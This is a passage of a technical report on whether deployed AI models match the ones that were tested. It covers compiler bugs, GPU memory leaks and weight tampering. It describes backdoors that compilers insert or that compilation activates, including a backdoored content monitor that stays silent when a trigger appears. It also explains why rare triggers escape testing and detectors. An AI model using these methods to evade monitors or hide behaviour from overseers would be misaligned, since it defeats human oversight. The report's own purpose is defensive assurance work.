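The last step of diverse double-compiling is to compare two files, and nobody has an equally simple way to check that a finished chip matches its design. Wheeler adds that chip designers often buy parts of a design under terms that forbid them to see what is inside. He suggests that a tester could instead run the checks on a computer built from reprogrammable chips, whose manufacturer knows less about how they will be used. The engineer Gabriel Somlo has built a complete Linux computer this way. It ran at about 65 megahertz in 2020, which is slow but adequate for double-compiling. Such a computer could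 check the software that builds an accelerator's compiler, but not the accelerator itself.

A second GPU compiler would still be useful for testing what the first one did to a model. The two compilers would produce different machine code, so comparing bytes would be pointless, but a tester could run both versions of the model and compare their answers, much as recomputation does with a second machine. Double-compiling doesn't check the compiled model, and a compiler binary can match its source perfectly and still turn a tested model into one that behaves differently.

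## Machine-learning compilers: when the compiled model differs from the tested one

Suppose the laboratory tested the insurer's model in PyTorch, a common framework for building neural networks, without compiling it. The insurer compiled the same weights for its own chips to make the model run faster. Whether the laboratory's results apply to the live service depends on what the compiler changed.

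### What the compiler changes

A machine-learning compiler works on a graph of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, adding a list of numbers, or replacing negative results with zero. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. The compiler first extracts the graph from the developer's Python program, then rewrites the graph and generates low-level code from it, and finally uses other compilers to turn that code into machine instructions.

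The most important rewriting step is usually fusion, in which the compiler merges several operations into one. If a chip performs the operations separately, it has to fetch numbers from its main memory before each one and write the results back afterwards, which is slow. Fusion keeps the intermediate results in a small, fast memory on the chip. Large arrays don't fit there, so the compiler also cuts them into tiles, which the chip processes one at a time.

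For *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026), Google engineers sampled about 200,000 programs running on the company's TPUs. More than 40 percent had over 10,000 operations, even with each fused group counted as one, and the largest fused groups contained thousands of operations. Standard debugging tools can't capture the intermediate results within these groups because those results never reach main memory.

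Compilers also simplify arithmetic. In an example from *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the compiler replaces ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are algebraically equal, but their results can differ because a computer rounds at each step and the second has fewer steps. A compiler may also change the precision, for instance by using 32-bit numbers where the developer specified 16-bit ones, because the chip's circuits work in 32 bits.

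### Why two correct compilations disagree

Many language models compute in bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The order of addition therefore affects the total of 256, 1 and 1:

- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

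Code compiled to keep the running total in 32 bits and round only at the end gives 258 in either order. All three calculations follow the rules of the arithmetic they use.

Multiplying large matrices means adding up thousands of products for each result, and these can be added in many different orders. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU routines split up these sums differently depending on the size of the input. Because serving software groups questions together, the order of addition for one question can depend on how many others arrived at the same moment. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that outputs also differ between GPUs, even with the same model, prompt and software.

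Most of these differences are in the last digit and have no visible effect. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that a last-digit difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first. The rest of the answer then continues from a different token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The outputs varied even though the models always picked the most probable token. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

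Since exact agreement is rare, an overseer needs another standard for a faithful compilation, and Chen and colleagues define three. Let M(x) be the original model's scores for an input x, and C(x) the compiled model's scores.

- Semantic equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every possible input.
- Decision equivalence: the highest-scoring answer is the same for every possible input.
- Observable decision equivalence: the highest-scoring answer is the same for every input in a finite sample.

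In one experiment, researchers compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and on a GPU, and compared the results on 100 random test images. The scores differed by less than a millionth in every combination, but the chosen labels were the same. The compilers therefore failed the strictest standard, identical scores, but met the weakest, identical labels on the tested images. An overseer would want decision equivalence, meaning identical labels on every possible input, but nobody can establish that by testing because there are too many inputs.

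### Compilers that make mistakes

Compilers also have ordinary bugs. Some crash the compiler or the compiled program, which at least alerts engineers. Others let the program finish but return wrong numbers. Cano and colleagues call these silent numerical miscompilations and consider them the hardest kind to catch. Google checks XLA with nearly 200,000 test cases, and running them all on every supported device takes well over a million executions, but silent errors still get through. A newer testing effort, which uses random test programs, checks on real workloads and teams of AI agents, has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, with another 103 findings under review. It deliberately tests settings that the compiler doesn't use by default, so these totals don't show how many bugs affected a running service.

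Li and colleagues examined 296 bug reports from April 2024 to April 2025 that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority. Of these, 138 were about torch.compile, and 57 of those concerned wrong outputs. They also collected 116 confirmed bugs of this type and tried five leading testing tools, which together detected only 33.8 percent of the bugs in the study's benchmark. One wrong-output bug stopped OLMo, an open language model, from converging during training.

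### The compiler fault that degraded Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate faults that overlapped in time, one of them in XLA's compiler for TPUs.

When Claude generates text, the software ranks the possible next tokens and picks one from near the top. The model computed its scores in bf16, but the compiler by default converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different steps could then rank different tokens highest, and sometimes the best token was dropped. Anthropic had noticed occasional dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code that picks tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

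Removing it exposed a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the highest-scoring tokens. This method was supposed to risk errors only among the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results.

The fault began on 25 or 26 August. Anthropic withdrew the change from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, so the fault lasted about ten days on Haiku 3.5 and more than two weeks on Opus 3. The company also withdrew the change from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there. The engineers then switched to an exact method and to 32-bit precision for some additional operations.

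Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not reveal the problem. The company explained that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so an occasional wrong word had little effect on test scores. The same prompt could also work in one request and fail in the next, and the fault's behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, or when engineers switched on debugging tools. Privacy controls limited which conversations the engineers could read. Users eventually provided the decisive evidence. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked them for detailed reports that helped its staff identify and isolate the bugs.

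The compiler fault did not alter the weights, so a regulator who compared weight hashes during those weeks would have found a match, even though the service was no longer selecting words the way the tested system had.

### A compiler that adds a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input, called the trigger, sets off. Most research on backdoors in neural networks has looked for them in the training data or the weights. The Cambridge-led study *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) was the first to demonstrate that a compiler can add a backdoor that is absent from both. The researchers altered TVM, an open-source machine-learning compiler, so that it inserted extra operations into the models it compiled. Their blog post, *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, presents the work as extending Thompson's argument to machine learning.

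The backdoor worked every time in tests on an image classifier and on text classifiers. It did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and its effect on speed was negligible. One of the text classifiers, built to flag harmful content, correctly flagged a violent passage but reported nothing harmful when the passage contained the trigger. This result is directly relevant to claims about monitoring, because operators compile AI monitors like any other model.

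Existing defences mostly inspect the training data, the weights or the training procedure, none of which contained any trace of the backdoor. Clifford and colleagues also examined the compiled program, using a tool that reconstructs readable code from a binary. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines. They could find the added lines because they knew what to look for, and they judged that detecting the backdoor from the binary would be intractable for someone who did not.

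The attack requires control of the compiler, which few people have. The researchers consider three ways an attacker could gain it: a user downloads a model that someone else has compiled, a user installs a compiler binary without checking it, or an attacker contributes a malicious component to a legitimate compiler project.

### A model that changes when an honest compiler compiles it

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to corrupt the compiler. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model, and the victim downloads it, tests it, finds nothing wrong and compiles it with official, unmodified software. The attacker has trained the model to use the tiny rounding differences that compilation introduces, so that the trigger controls the model's answer only after compilation.

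The experiments covered all 36 combinations of six image classifiers, three compilers (torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime) and two processors (an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPU).

| Measurement | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| How often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer | About as often as chance: 10 percent with ten classes, 1 percent with a hundred | 96.6 to 100 percent |
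| Agreement between the two versions on ordinary images | n/a | At least 99.9 percent |
| Result of four backdoor detectors | Similar to a clean model | Not tested |

The attack also worked with two other compilers, including NVIDIA's TensorRT, and on the small language models BERT and RoBERTa. Retraining the model slightly before compiling it, a common practice, weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. On three classifiers, the attack's success rate fell from about 100 percent to 24, 18 and 5 percent, all still above chance.

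The researchers then tested whether compilation could have similar effects on models that nobody had tampered with. They used torch.compile on a GPU to compile 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In 31 of them, they found "natural triggers", patterns that made the compiled model label an image differently from the original at least 80 percent of the time, whatever the rest of the image contained.

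This second result is less alarming than the word "trigger" suggests. The researchers searched for images on which a model's top two labels were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could change the outcome. The patterns covered much of the image, and nobody had chosen the resulting label. Still, the survey shows that decision equivalence fails for popular models, even though 100 random images had shown no disagreement in the earlier experiment.

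The backdoors in both studies changed a classifier's label. Neither study attacked a large generative model, so it is unclear how well either method would work on a system that writes long answers. Monitors are often small classifiers, though, so the results may apply more directly to them than to the models they check.

### Testing the compiled model

The laboratory should test the compiled model. This catches any compiler fault that affects a sizeable share of ordinary inputs, whether the cause was a bug or sabotage, without requiring the laboratory to read the compiler's code.

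How often the fault appears limits what testing can catch. If it affects a fraction p of inputs, a tester who tries n random inputs will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 3/p inputs. A fault in one answer out of a hundred takes about 300 tests, and a fault in one out of ten thousand takes about 30,000, which is still practical for an automated test.

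A deliberate trigger can be far rarer. Clifford and colleagues calculated that their text trigger was one of about 4.8 million possibilities, and it didn't appear anywhere in Wikipedia. A tester who knew the trigger's general form could try them all in under an hour and a half at a thousand texts a second. Without that knowledge, random testing would have almost no chance of finding it. The image trigger had 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to search even for a tester who knew its form.

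A test can also trigger a fault without detecting it. Anthropic's evaluations measured whether answers were good, and Claude's answers were usually good enough. A more sensitive test runs the same inputs through the compiled model and an uncompiled reference version, then compares their scores at each step, allowing for rounding differences. Google's engineers do this for XLA and then narrow any disagreement down to a single operation inside a fused group. Such a comparison would have been more likely to catch the Claude fault, provided it covered the step that picks tokens and used the live service's batch sizes. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one component at a time. Anthropic's remedies were more sensitive evaluations and continuous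 evaluation of its production systems.

Identifying which compiled model to test can also be hard. torch.compile compiles the model while the program is running and may produce several versions for different circumstances. Some of the bugs Li and colleagues catalogued arose because the software reused a stored version in a situation it did not fit. Google's tuning software keeps searching for faster settings, and Cano and colleagues note that a setting that is unusual today may later become the default. A test result therefore applies to one build on one kind of chip. The insurer could fix the build in advance, give the laboratory that build, and report its hash alongside the hash of the weights. It would then need a new test whenever it updated the compiler.

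Chen and colleagues' experiments show why the exact build matters. They made one model whose backdoor trigger worked 99.8 percent of the time with torch.compile on a GPU, but no more often than chance in the other five combinations of compiler and hardware. A laboratory that compiled this model with different software could not have found the backdoor, even if it had known the trigger. Another model's trigger worked in all six combinations, so agreement between two compilers does not prove that a model is safe.

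Some backdoor detectors need gradients, which show how each output would respond to small changes in the input or the weights. Compiled models usually lack the functions that compute gradients. A laboratory should therefore inspect the internals of the original model and test the behaviour of the compiled one.

Operators can also check inputs while the service is running. Clifford and colleagues suggest running each input twice, once with a little random noise added. The noise would destroy a delicate trigger, so the two answers would differ. The check doubles the computation, and Clifford and colleagues expect that an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

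### Whether open source would have helped

In the Claude case, an open-source compiler would probably have shortened the search for the cause. The TPU-specific part of XLA is closed, so Anthropic had to work with Google's compiler team on a fix. It is less clear whether outsiders would have found the bug beforehand, because until recently few people read compiler code looking for mistakes, and those who did were slow.

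Justin Lebar, a compiler engineer, used AI models to write a program that generated random test cases for ptxas, NVIDIA's closed compiler for the last step to machine code. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) reports 40 miscompiled programs in three days and, a week later, about 80, some of them probably due to the same bugs. He found bugs in AMD's open compiler at roughly the same rate, so openness had not made the code noticeably more reliable. It did make repairs easier, because AMD soon fixed five of the bugs and Lebar could apply the fixes at once or write his own.

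He then had 50 AI agents at a time read the source of AMD's compiler, which is part of LLVM, and they reported a bug every four minutes. Agents reading LLVM's code for ordinary processors reported almost two a minute. These bugs were less serious on average, and some reports were false alarms, but one was a dangerous flaw in how programs share memory, of a kind that is very hard to find by random testing. The work cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. Nobody outside NVIDIA can have agents read the source of ptxas, although Lebar wondered whether a model could find bugs by reading the binary. Google already has agents read its closed TPU code, so it gets this benefit without publishing anything.

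Clifford and colleagues concluded that auditing source code could stop the ImpNet attack in only one of their three scenarios, where an attacker contributes a malicious component. Automated scanners would miss the component because its code contains no recognisable error, so someone would have to review it line by line. Reproducible builds of open-source compilers would also protect users who install a compiler binary. A user who receives a compiled model could discard it and compile the original with a checked compiler. The researchers urge users of safety-critical models to refuse both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

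Open source would not have stopped Chen and colleagues' attack. The three main compilers they used are open source, and they ran unmodified official versions. An auditor could read every line and find nothing wrong, because the attack depends on permissible rounding. Formal proof doesn't yet help either. The researchers note that current methods for verifying machine-learning compilers cover a limited set of transformations and are designed to find logic errors, whereas these deviations are a normal part of floating-point arithmetic.

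A more promising remedy is to remove the differences. Cooper and colleagues made the order of addition depend only on the size of the problem. The linear layers, which do most of a language model's matrix multiplication, then gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Their software ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier reproducible method. If the laboratory and the insurer both used such software for the whole model, the trigger would have the same effect in the test as in the live service. The laboratory would still have to find the trigger, but detectors that failed on the uncompiled model would have a real backdoor to detect.

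## GPU memory leaks: who else can read a model's conversations

Even if the insurer's compiled model behaves exactly like the tested one, a stranger may be able to read what customers ask it. GPUs are expensive, so several programs or customers often share one. In January 2024, security researchers showed that one program could read data another had just left behind on GPUs from several makers.

### Data left in local memory

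Each of a GPU's many compute units has its own portion of the small, fast memory that fused operations use. Programmers call this local memory, as opposed to the large global memory that all the units share.

A GPU runs work as a series of short programs called kernels. One kernel might multiply the matrices in a single layer of a language model. When it finishes, its data stays in local memory until something overwrites or clears it, and the next kernel to run may belong to someone else. Operating systems clear ordinary memory before giving it to another program. GPU makers often skipped this step because clearing takes time and leftover data rarely did much harm when GPUs only drew graphics.

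Researchers had known about the risk for years. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) described leaks of leftover data on NVIDIA chips. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), Zhou, Diao and colleagues recovered data that Google Chrome, Adobe Reader and other programs had left in GPU memory, and found that such attacks also worked on cloud platforms.

### What LeftoverLocals recovered

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that the problem extended to other makers' chips and to language models. Sorensen found the flaw while working at Trail of Bits, a security company. In his test, one program filled local memory with a known value, and a second looked for that value in local memory it had not yet written to. The second program could belong to a different user or run in a separate container, a software enclosure meant to keep programs apart. The test needed no special privileges or source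 code.

The largest demonstration used a desktop graphics card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT. It has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, or about 5.5 megabytes in total, and all of this was exposed each time a kernel ran. The language model had 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers, each with its own matrix multiplication:

- 84 units × 64 kilobytes ≈ 5.5 megabytes per kernel
- 33 layers × 5.5 megabytes ≈ 181 megabytes per query

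The second figure covers one pass through the layers. A model makes a new pass for every token it generates, so a long answer exposes local memory many more times.

Roughly half the leaked data was model weights, and the rest was values computed from the conversation. The weights totalled about 80 megabytes, far too little to copy a model of several gigabytes but enough to identify a publicly available one. With a public copy of the model, the researchers could reconstruct another user's chat responses as the model produced them. The recovered text had a few repeated, missing or wrong words, though some of the wrong words were close in meaning to the originals.

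The demonstration worked only if the attacker's program ran on the same machine at the same time and the victim was using a model the attacker could download. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals*, the blog post on which the paper is based, explains that the researchers also replaced one routine in llama.cpp, the software running the model, with a more conventional version. They believed a more complicated calculation would have worked without the change. A victim would have had little chance of noticing, because the affected systems neither blocked nor logged such reads.

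### How the makers responded

Trail of Bits reported the flaw in September 2023 to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. The makers had 125 days to test and repair their products before publication. The researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors.

| Vendor | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak found | Optional protective mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Leak found | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips; the M2 MacBook Air was still affected in January 2024 |
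| Qualcomm | Leak found | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak in the researchers' tests, but Google found one on other devices | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No leak found | Said its devices were not affected |
| Arm | Some unexplained nonzero data | Said the data did not come from a leak |
| Intel | No leak found | No reply |

Apple first replied to the researchers three days before publication. 9to5Mac's *Apple GPU security flaw confirmed in iPhone 12 and M2 MacBook Air* reported that the company acknowledged the flaw in those two devices.

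AMD's security bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes a new mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers, another kind of fast on-chip storage, between them. The mode is off by default, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that several processes would otherwise use at once. An up-to-date driver therefore doesn't show that a machine is protected, and an overseer would have to check whether an administrator had switched the mode on.

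AMD last revised the bulletin in July 2025. That version listed updates for the MI200 and MI300 data-centre chips, but Windows drivers for several older desktop cards were not due until October, and owners of some other data-centre cards had to ask AMD's engineers what was available.

A second AMD leak became public in February 2025. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* reports that the company's Linux drivers did not always clear global memory, so one process could read what another had left there. Linux kernel 6.10 contains the fix. The flaw did not affect Instinct chips, the AMD chips that data centres mostly use for AI.

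### Neighbours on a data-centre GPU

Trail of Bits thought in 2024 that large cloud providers were probably safe from LeftoverLocals because they rented out whole GPUs or divided them with conservative technology. It could not confirm this because outsiders know little about how those systems work. Providers also have a strong reason to share GPUs among customers. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), packing more customers onto each chip spreads its cost but weakens the isolation between them. Protections such as encrypted memory slow the work and make sharing harder.

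NVIDIA's main answer is Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG, which splits one chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own compute units and memory. NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* promises "hardware-level isolation" between them. Nobody has reported a LeftoverLocals-style leak of text across these partitions, but several teams have found side channels that let one customer learn about another's work from small delays in their own.

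In *Behind Bars* (2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues tested MIG, which splits one GPU into partitions, on NVIDIA's H100. From one partition, they could identify which of 20 language models was running in another with a score of about 94 percent (an average that combines precision and recall). For one small model, they inferred the exact number of tokens in answers of 30 to 100 tokens 97.4 percent of the time. The attack also worked on the newer H200. Confidential computing is supposed to support MIG partitions, but the researchers couldn't test that combination because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for it.

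Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found two more leaks between partitions on the GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. They identified language models and other GPU programs with around 90 percent accuracy or more, and estimated how many tokens a small model had processed to within 4.6 on average. A classifier trained on one provider's machine still picked the right model out of 20 in 72 percent of cases on another provider's machine. NVIDIA told them it did not consider this a security issue, because the leaked information was coarse and untrusted customers do not share the high-speed link involved. The researchers replied that their attack does not require sharing that link.

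*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) studied NVIDIA's vGPU technology, which Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud and others use to let virtual machines take turns on one GPU. It found that one customer could identify the web pages another was viewing on a virtual desktop with up to 91 percent accuracy. NVIDIA gave a similar answer here, deciding that this was not a bug but saying that newer chips would improve the isolation. *NVBleed* (2025) reported leaks over the links between GPUs in the same server.

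NVIDIA is right that these leaks are coarse. None revealed a word of anyone's conversation, although a long input followed by a short answer suggests that someone is summarising a document. Gu, Levine and colleagues assumed that the model handled one prompt at a time, but the insurer's service groups many customers' questions together, so a neighbour might see a set of answer lengths without knowing which belonged to whom. Still, the results contradict a plain reading of "isolation", and an overseer who needs to keep even the choice of model secret should not rely on a partition.

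### Leaks in the serving software

Customers of a large chatbot usually share the serving software as well as the chip, and leaks in that software can expose complete text. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI temporarily took ChatGPT offline in 2023 after a caching bug let some users see the titles and histories of other people's chats. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) found that prompts could still be recovered from a serving program's memory after the model had answered, even while the program handled other customers' requests. The software had made several copies of each prompt and released them without erasing the contents.

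Shi and colleagues also used a known flaw in an older version of vLLM, a popular serving program, to mix two users' data on the GPU. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model, and it greeted both as Alice. Their remedy encrypts each user's data with a separate key, so the serving software handles only unreadable data. A small trusted program of 5,600 lines decrypts the data for the GPU and tracks where each user's data is stored. In their tests, the remedy reduced the number of requests served by about 4 to 11 percent, depending on the configuration.

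Under this design, the serving software would handle only encrypted text, so it couldn't usefully copy conversations to the monitor and the log. The trusted program would have to make those copies instead, and would then belong to the trusted computing base of the monitoring and logging claims. At 5,600 lines, it is short enough for someone to read.

### Lost confidentiality and lost integrity

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data) from integrity (nobody has changed the data without authorisation). Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) lists the official severity ratings for LeftoverLocals as "high" for confidentiality impact and "none" for integrity impact. AMD gave its 2025 leak the same two ratings.

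The insurer's three oversight claims are mainly about integrity. Someone who exploited LeftoverLocals could have read a customer's question, the model's answer, the verdict of an AI monitor running on the same GPU, or text on its way to the log. But they could not have deleted a log entry, changed the monitor's verdict or altered a weight, so all three claims would have remained true.

Information stolen from a GPU can be used to undermine oversight later. If a GPU handled the secret key that signs log entries, a thief who also had access to the log storage could add false entries with valid signatures. If a testing laboratory ran its confidential questions on a shared GPU, the developer of the model under test might obtain them and train the model to answer them. The results would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. An overseer should therefore identify the secrets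 that an oversight claim depends on and keep them off shared hardware.

Other flaws damage both properties. The exploit against vLLM exposed Alice's name and gave Bob a wrong answer, because the attacker had taken control of the serving software. Where that software also writes the log, the attacker could falsify the log too. *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that flipping bits in GPU memory can let an attacker read and write other programs' data.

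Shi and colleagues' design does not protect the integrity of results, because they assume users can detect seriously degraded answers. Claude's users did notice the 2025 compiler fault, but it affected one model for more than two weeks. Protecting conversations from other customers gives a regulator little assurance that the answers are correct.

### Whether open drivers would have prevented the leak

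The tests found leaks on chips from both AMD, whose Linux driver and most of whose computing software were open, and Apple, whose drivers are closed. They found no leak on chips from Intel, which publishes its Linux drivers, or from NVIDIA, which kept most of its stack closed. Eleven devices are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results don't suggest that openness prevented the flaw.

Trail of Bits suggested that NVIDIA may have avoided the leak it found on other companies' chips because researchers had already exposed leaks on NVIDIA's. In 2013, *CUDA Leaks* reported that only NVIDIA could fix one of those earlier leaks, because its driver was closed-source. If NVIDIA fixed it in response, outside testing improved a driver that outsiders could not read.

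Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, cleared the local memory of AMD chips after each kernel, but it used a second kernel to do so. Another user's kernel could run between the two and read the data first. The mistake was visible in the source code, but it became widely known only after Sorensen tested the hardware.

Openness was more useful once people knew about the problem. Anyone can read the change that fixed AMD's second leak in Linux. Trail of Bits had to retest Apple's devices to find out which still leaked, and Apple did not say what it had changed on each. Openness also helped the GH200 study. One of its two leaks arises in NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues used a modified copy of that driver in their experiments. The other arises in undocumented hardware counters, whose behaviour they had to work out from measurements.

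A routine test would probably have caught LeftoverLocals sooner. The standard for Vulkan, a common GPU programming interface, already required GPU software to preserve the operating system's guarantees about whether one process can read another's memory. Several products broke that rule, and Trail of Bits knew of no portable test suite that checked for even simple leaks. Such a test is as easy to run on a closed chip as on an open one.

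Readable tools matter more for programmers who want to protect themselves without waiting for the maker to fix the leak. They can add instructions that fill local memory with zeros at the end of each kernel. But a compiler may remove these instructions to save time, because nothing reads the zeros. To check whether it has, the programmer must inspect the compiled GPU code, which systems rarely keep as a separate file and few tools can analyse.

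## Model weights altered in memory after they were checked

Memory leaks only expose data, but other researchers have changed data in memory, including the weights of running models. The insurer may check its weights against the laboratory's hash each time the service starts, but the service can then run for weeks, and the check can't detect changes made to the weights during that time.

### From storage to GPU memory

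Model weights are first stored as files, often totaling more than a hundred gigabytes. A typical service checks these files but does not check the weights again after loading them into memory.

| Stage | Where the weights are | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Files from the publisher | Signature and hashes |
| Storage | The insurer's disks | Hashes, if the insurer repeats the comparison |
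| Loading | The server's main memory | None |
| Service, for days or weeks | GPU memory | Error correction for stray bit flips, if switched on |

Loading a model often changes its weights for legitimate reasons. The serving software may divide them among several GPUs, rearrange them to suit the chip, or round them to fewer bits to save space. The copy in GPU memory then has a different hash from the published file even if nobody has tampered with the weights. To check that copy, the insurer would first have to load the model under trusted conditions and record the hash of the converted weights.

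### Model signing

The most developed check covers the model files. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

1. The publisher computes a hash of each file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
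2. The publisher signs the manifest with a secret key and distributes the signature as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
3. The user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature against the publisher's public certificate.

The manifest covers the weights, configuration files and tokenizer. Checking the tokenizer is useful because it turns text into numbers, so someone who altered it could change the model's answers without changing the weights. The checking tool is open source, and NVIDIA advises users to verify the tool's hash too.

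NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, so the signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released. It can't reveal earlier tampering, for example during training. The testing laboratory could use the same format to sign the weights it evaluated, and the regulator could then check the insurer's files without relying on the insurer. In NVIDIA's description, users verify the signature before they deploy the model, and there is no later check.

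### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could alter a model's weights after they have been checked. It worked with NVIDIA, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). The researchers remotely changed the weights of a model on an NVIDIA computing platform, and the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking care at once. 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, adds that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

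Ordinary security tools also missed the compromise, which Eclypsium describes as "outside the visibility of traditional security controls". These tools generally run within the operating system and look for suspicious files, programs and network traffic. If a device below the operating system changes numbers in memory, there may be none of these to find.

International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for the problem, an "integrity gap" between the model that an operator verified and the one producing answers. Eclypsium says an attacker could also alter system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task). A check on the main weights would not cover either.

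The attack has demanding requirements. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of CNN's story on the research, explains that the attacker needs access to the server's BMC or its data processing unit (DPU), a network device with its own processors, and that certain protective settings must be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

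NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. That is consistent with Eclypsium's account, since the attack required protections to be off. The standard protection is the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the server's memory each device can reach. Many servers have an IOMMU that is disabled. An outside intruder would have to get into the BMC or DPU and also find a badly configured server. The insurer's own administrators would face neither obstacle. NVIDIA's reply therefore offers little reassurance to a regulator who doubts the insurer, unless someone independent confirms the settings.

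Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject. It announced in a press release that it was selling security monitoring for the firmware and GPUs of AI data centres (Eclypsium, 2025), and it later joined an NVIDIA programme for start-ups. However, two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. NVIDIA has announced a new security platform that it says will guard against hardware attacks.

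A monitor that reads finished text might flag the dangerous advice about chest pain, but a somewhat higher probability of war wouldn't look suspicious. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could also lead a model to choose unsafe components when it writes software. A tester who didn't know which topic the attacker had chosen could easily miss changes like these.

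### One flipped bit

An attacker may be able to alter weights without the BMC or any other privileged access. GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, cells in nearby rows lose charge faster, and a bit can flip before the next refresh. Researchers demonstrated this effect, known as Rowhammer, on the main memory of ordinary computers more than a decade ago.

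Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. This workstation card, which cloud providers also offer, has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The researchers spent about 30 hours on each of four memory banks and found eight bits they could flip.

They then let the attacker and a victim take turns on the same GPU. The victim ran image classifiers that choose among 1,000 labels, so random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time. A single bit flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, from 80.26 percent to 0.08 percent, and a different flip cut it to 0.02 percent.

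Whether a flip causes damage depends on which bit it hits. The classifiers stored their weights in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction m. The value of a typical weight is

w = (−1)ˢ × (1 + m/1024) × 2^(e−15)

A weight of 0.5 has m = 0 and e = 14. Flipping the highest exponent bit raises e by 16, to 30, and the weight becomes 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight to only about 0.5005. The researchers tried four of their eight flips on five classifiers. Two flipped the highest exponent bit and ruined all five models, while the two that flipped a fraction bit lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but eight attempts with one of the harmful flips were enough, on average, to destroy nearly all accuracy.

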